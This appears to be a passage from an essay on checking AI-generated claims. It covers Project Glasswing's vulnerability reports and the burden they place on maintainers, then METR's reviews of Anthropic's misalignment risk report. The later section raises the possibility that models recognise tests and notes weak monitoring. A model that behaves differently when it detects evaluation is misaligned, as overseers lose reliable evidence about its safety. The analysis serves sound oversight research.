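The effort of checking matters much more when a model can produce thousands of claims. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to find security flaws in important software with its Claude models. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws found in open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the November ledger. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers.

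A reported flaw may be real but not yet fixed, so these figures do not show that most of the reports were false. Anthropic (2026) gives a higher figure of 629 patched flaws, which is still only about 12 per cent of those reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German technology site, explains that this figure includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck used only the ledger's "fixed" status.

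The share of reports counted as correct depends on who judges them. Outside security firms working with Anthropic reviewed 6,376 of its 37,966 candidate flaws and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real. That figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). VulnCheck reports that the curl project, which maintains a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. At most 44 per cent could therefore be confirmed as vulnerabilities.

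One project is a small sample, and the firms and the maintainers were answering different questions. A firm checks whether the flaw is real, while a maintainer also considers whether an attacker could reach it and whether the software was meant to resist that kind of attack. Claude and the maintainers also disagreed about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that, among findings both had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent.

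Someone would have to read every report even if all of them were true. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes human capacity to validate findings as the company's bottleneck. The outside firms have not reviewed about 31,600 of the candidates. At an hour each, reviewing them would take one person about 16 working years, not counting the time to write fixes. Neither the false acceptance rate nor the false rejection rate accounts for this time. The definition of an interactive proof limits the verifier's work on each claim but not the number of claims a prover may submit.

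Anthropic has passed some of this work on to maintainers by sending them 3,225 of the reported findings directly, without the independent check, in some cases because they had asked for everything. In November it lowered its totals after discovering that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, so maintainers had presumably spent time on the same bug twice. According to KIberblick, curl now accepts reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues, because of the "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

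KIberblick recommends treating a report without a reproducible demonstration as a candidate rather than a vulnerability, which would give the reporter something like a burden of production. KIberblick's own, much smaller project checks every finding before a maintainer sees it, and maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of the 120 flaws it reported. KIberblick therefore has an interest in this comparison, as does VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. A demonstration can show that a program crashes, but the maintainer may still have to work out whether an attacker could cause the crash in normal use.

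### Probably true, but not proved

A developer's claim that its models are safe is harder to check than a bug report because no single demonstration can settle it. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) as low. The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is.

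In October, the evaluation group METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers thought the claim of low risk was probably right, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

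These judgements are compatible because, like the judge's in *Winship*, they are made under different standards of proof. Suppose a reviewer is 80 per cent sure that the risk is low before she sees the developer's tests, and that the tests always give a reassuring result when it is. If they also give a reassuring result 70 per cent of the time when the risk is high, seeing one makes her only 85 per cent sure that the risk is low. If they do so just 5 per cent of the time when the risk is high, she becomes about 99 per cent sure. In the first case, she can say both that the claim is probably true and that the tests are weak evidence for it.

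The reviewers agreed mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so their agreement may not carry over to more capable models.

Anthropic's argument has another weakness, which the company partly acknowledges. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment it has failed to notice is "very unlikely", but it bases this on four claims that each rate such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify the stronger conclusion only if they are at least partly independent. Anthropic lists among the argument's limitations the possibility that models recognize tests more often than it believes, which could make both its experience with earlier models and its assessment of current ones too reassuring.

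Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced greater access for independent evaluators.

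Giving a reviewer more access does not necessarily help the public check the result. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen extensive non-public data, but according to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust the verifier, METR, as well as the prover, Anthropic.

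A year without a catastrophe also cannot show that a claim of low risk was right. Such a year has a 99 per cent chance of occurring if the annual risk is 1 per cent, and a 99.99 per cent chance if the risk is 0.01 per cent, so it hardly helps to tell the two risks apart.

METR's verdict also has no fixed consequence. A proof assistant excludes an unproved theorem, but an outside reviewer who finds a safety argument inadequate cannot withdraw the model. The October review covered models that Anthropic already had in July, and Anthropic, which had made the claim, still decided whether to keep using them.
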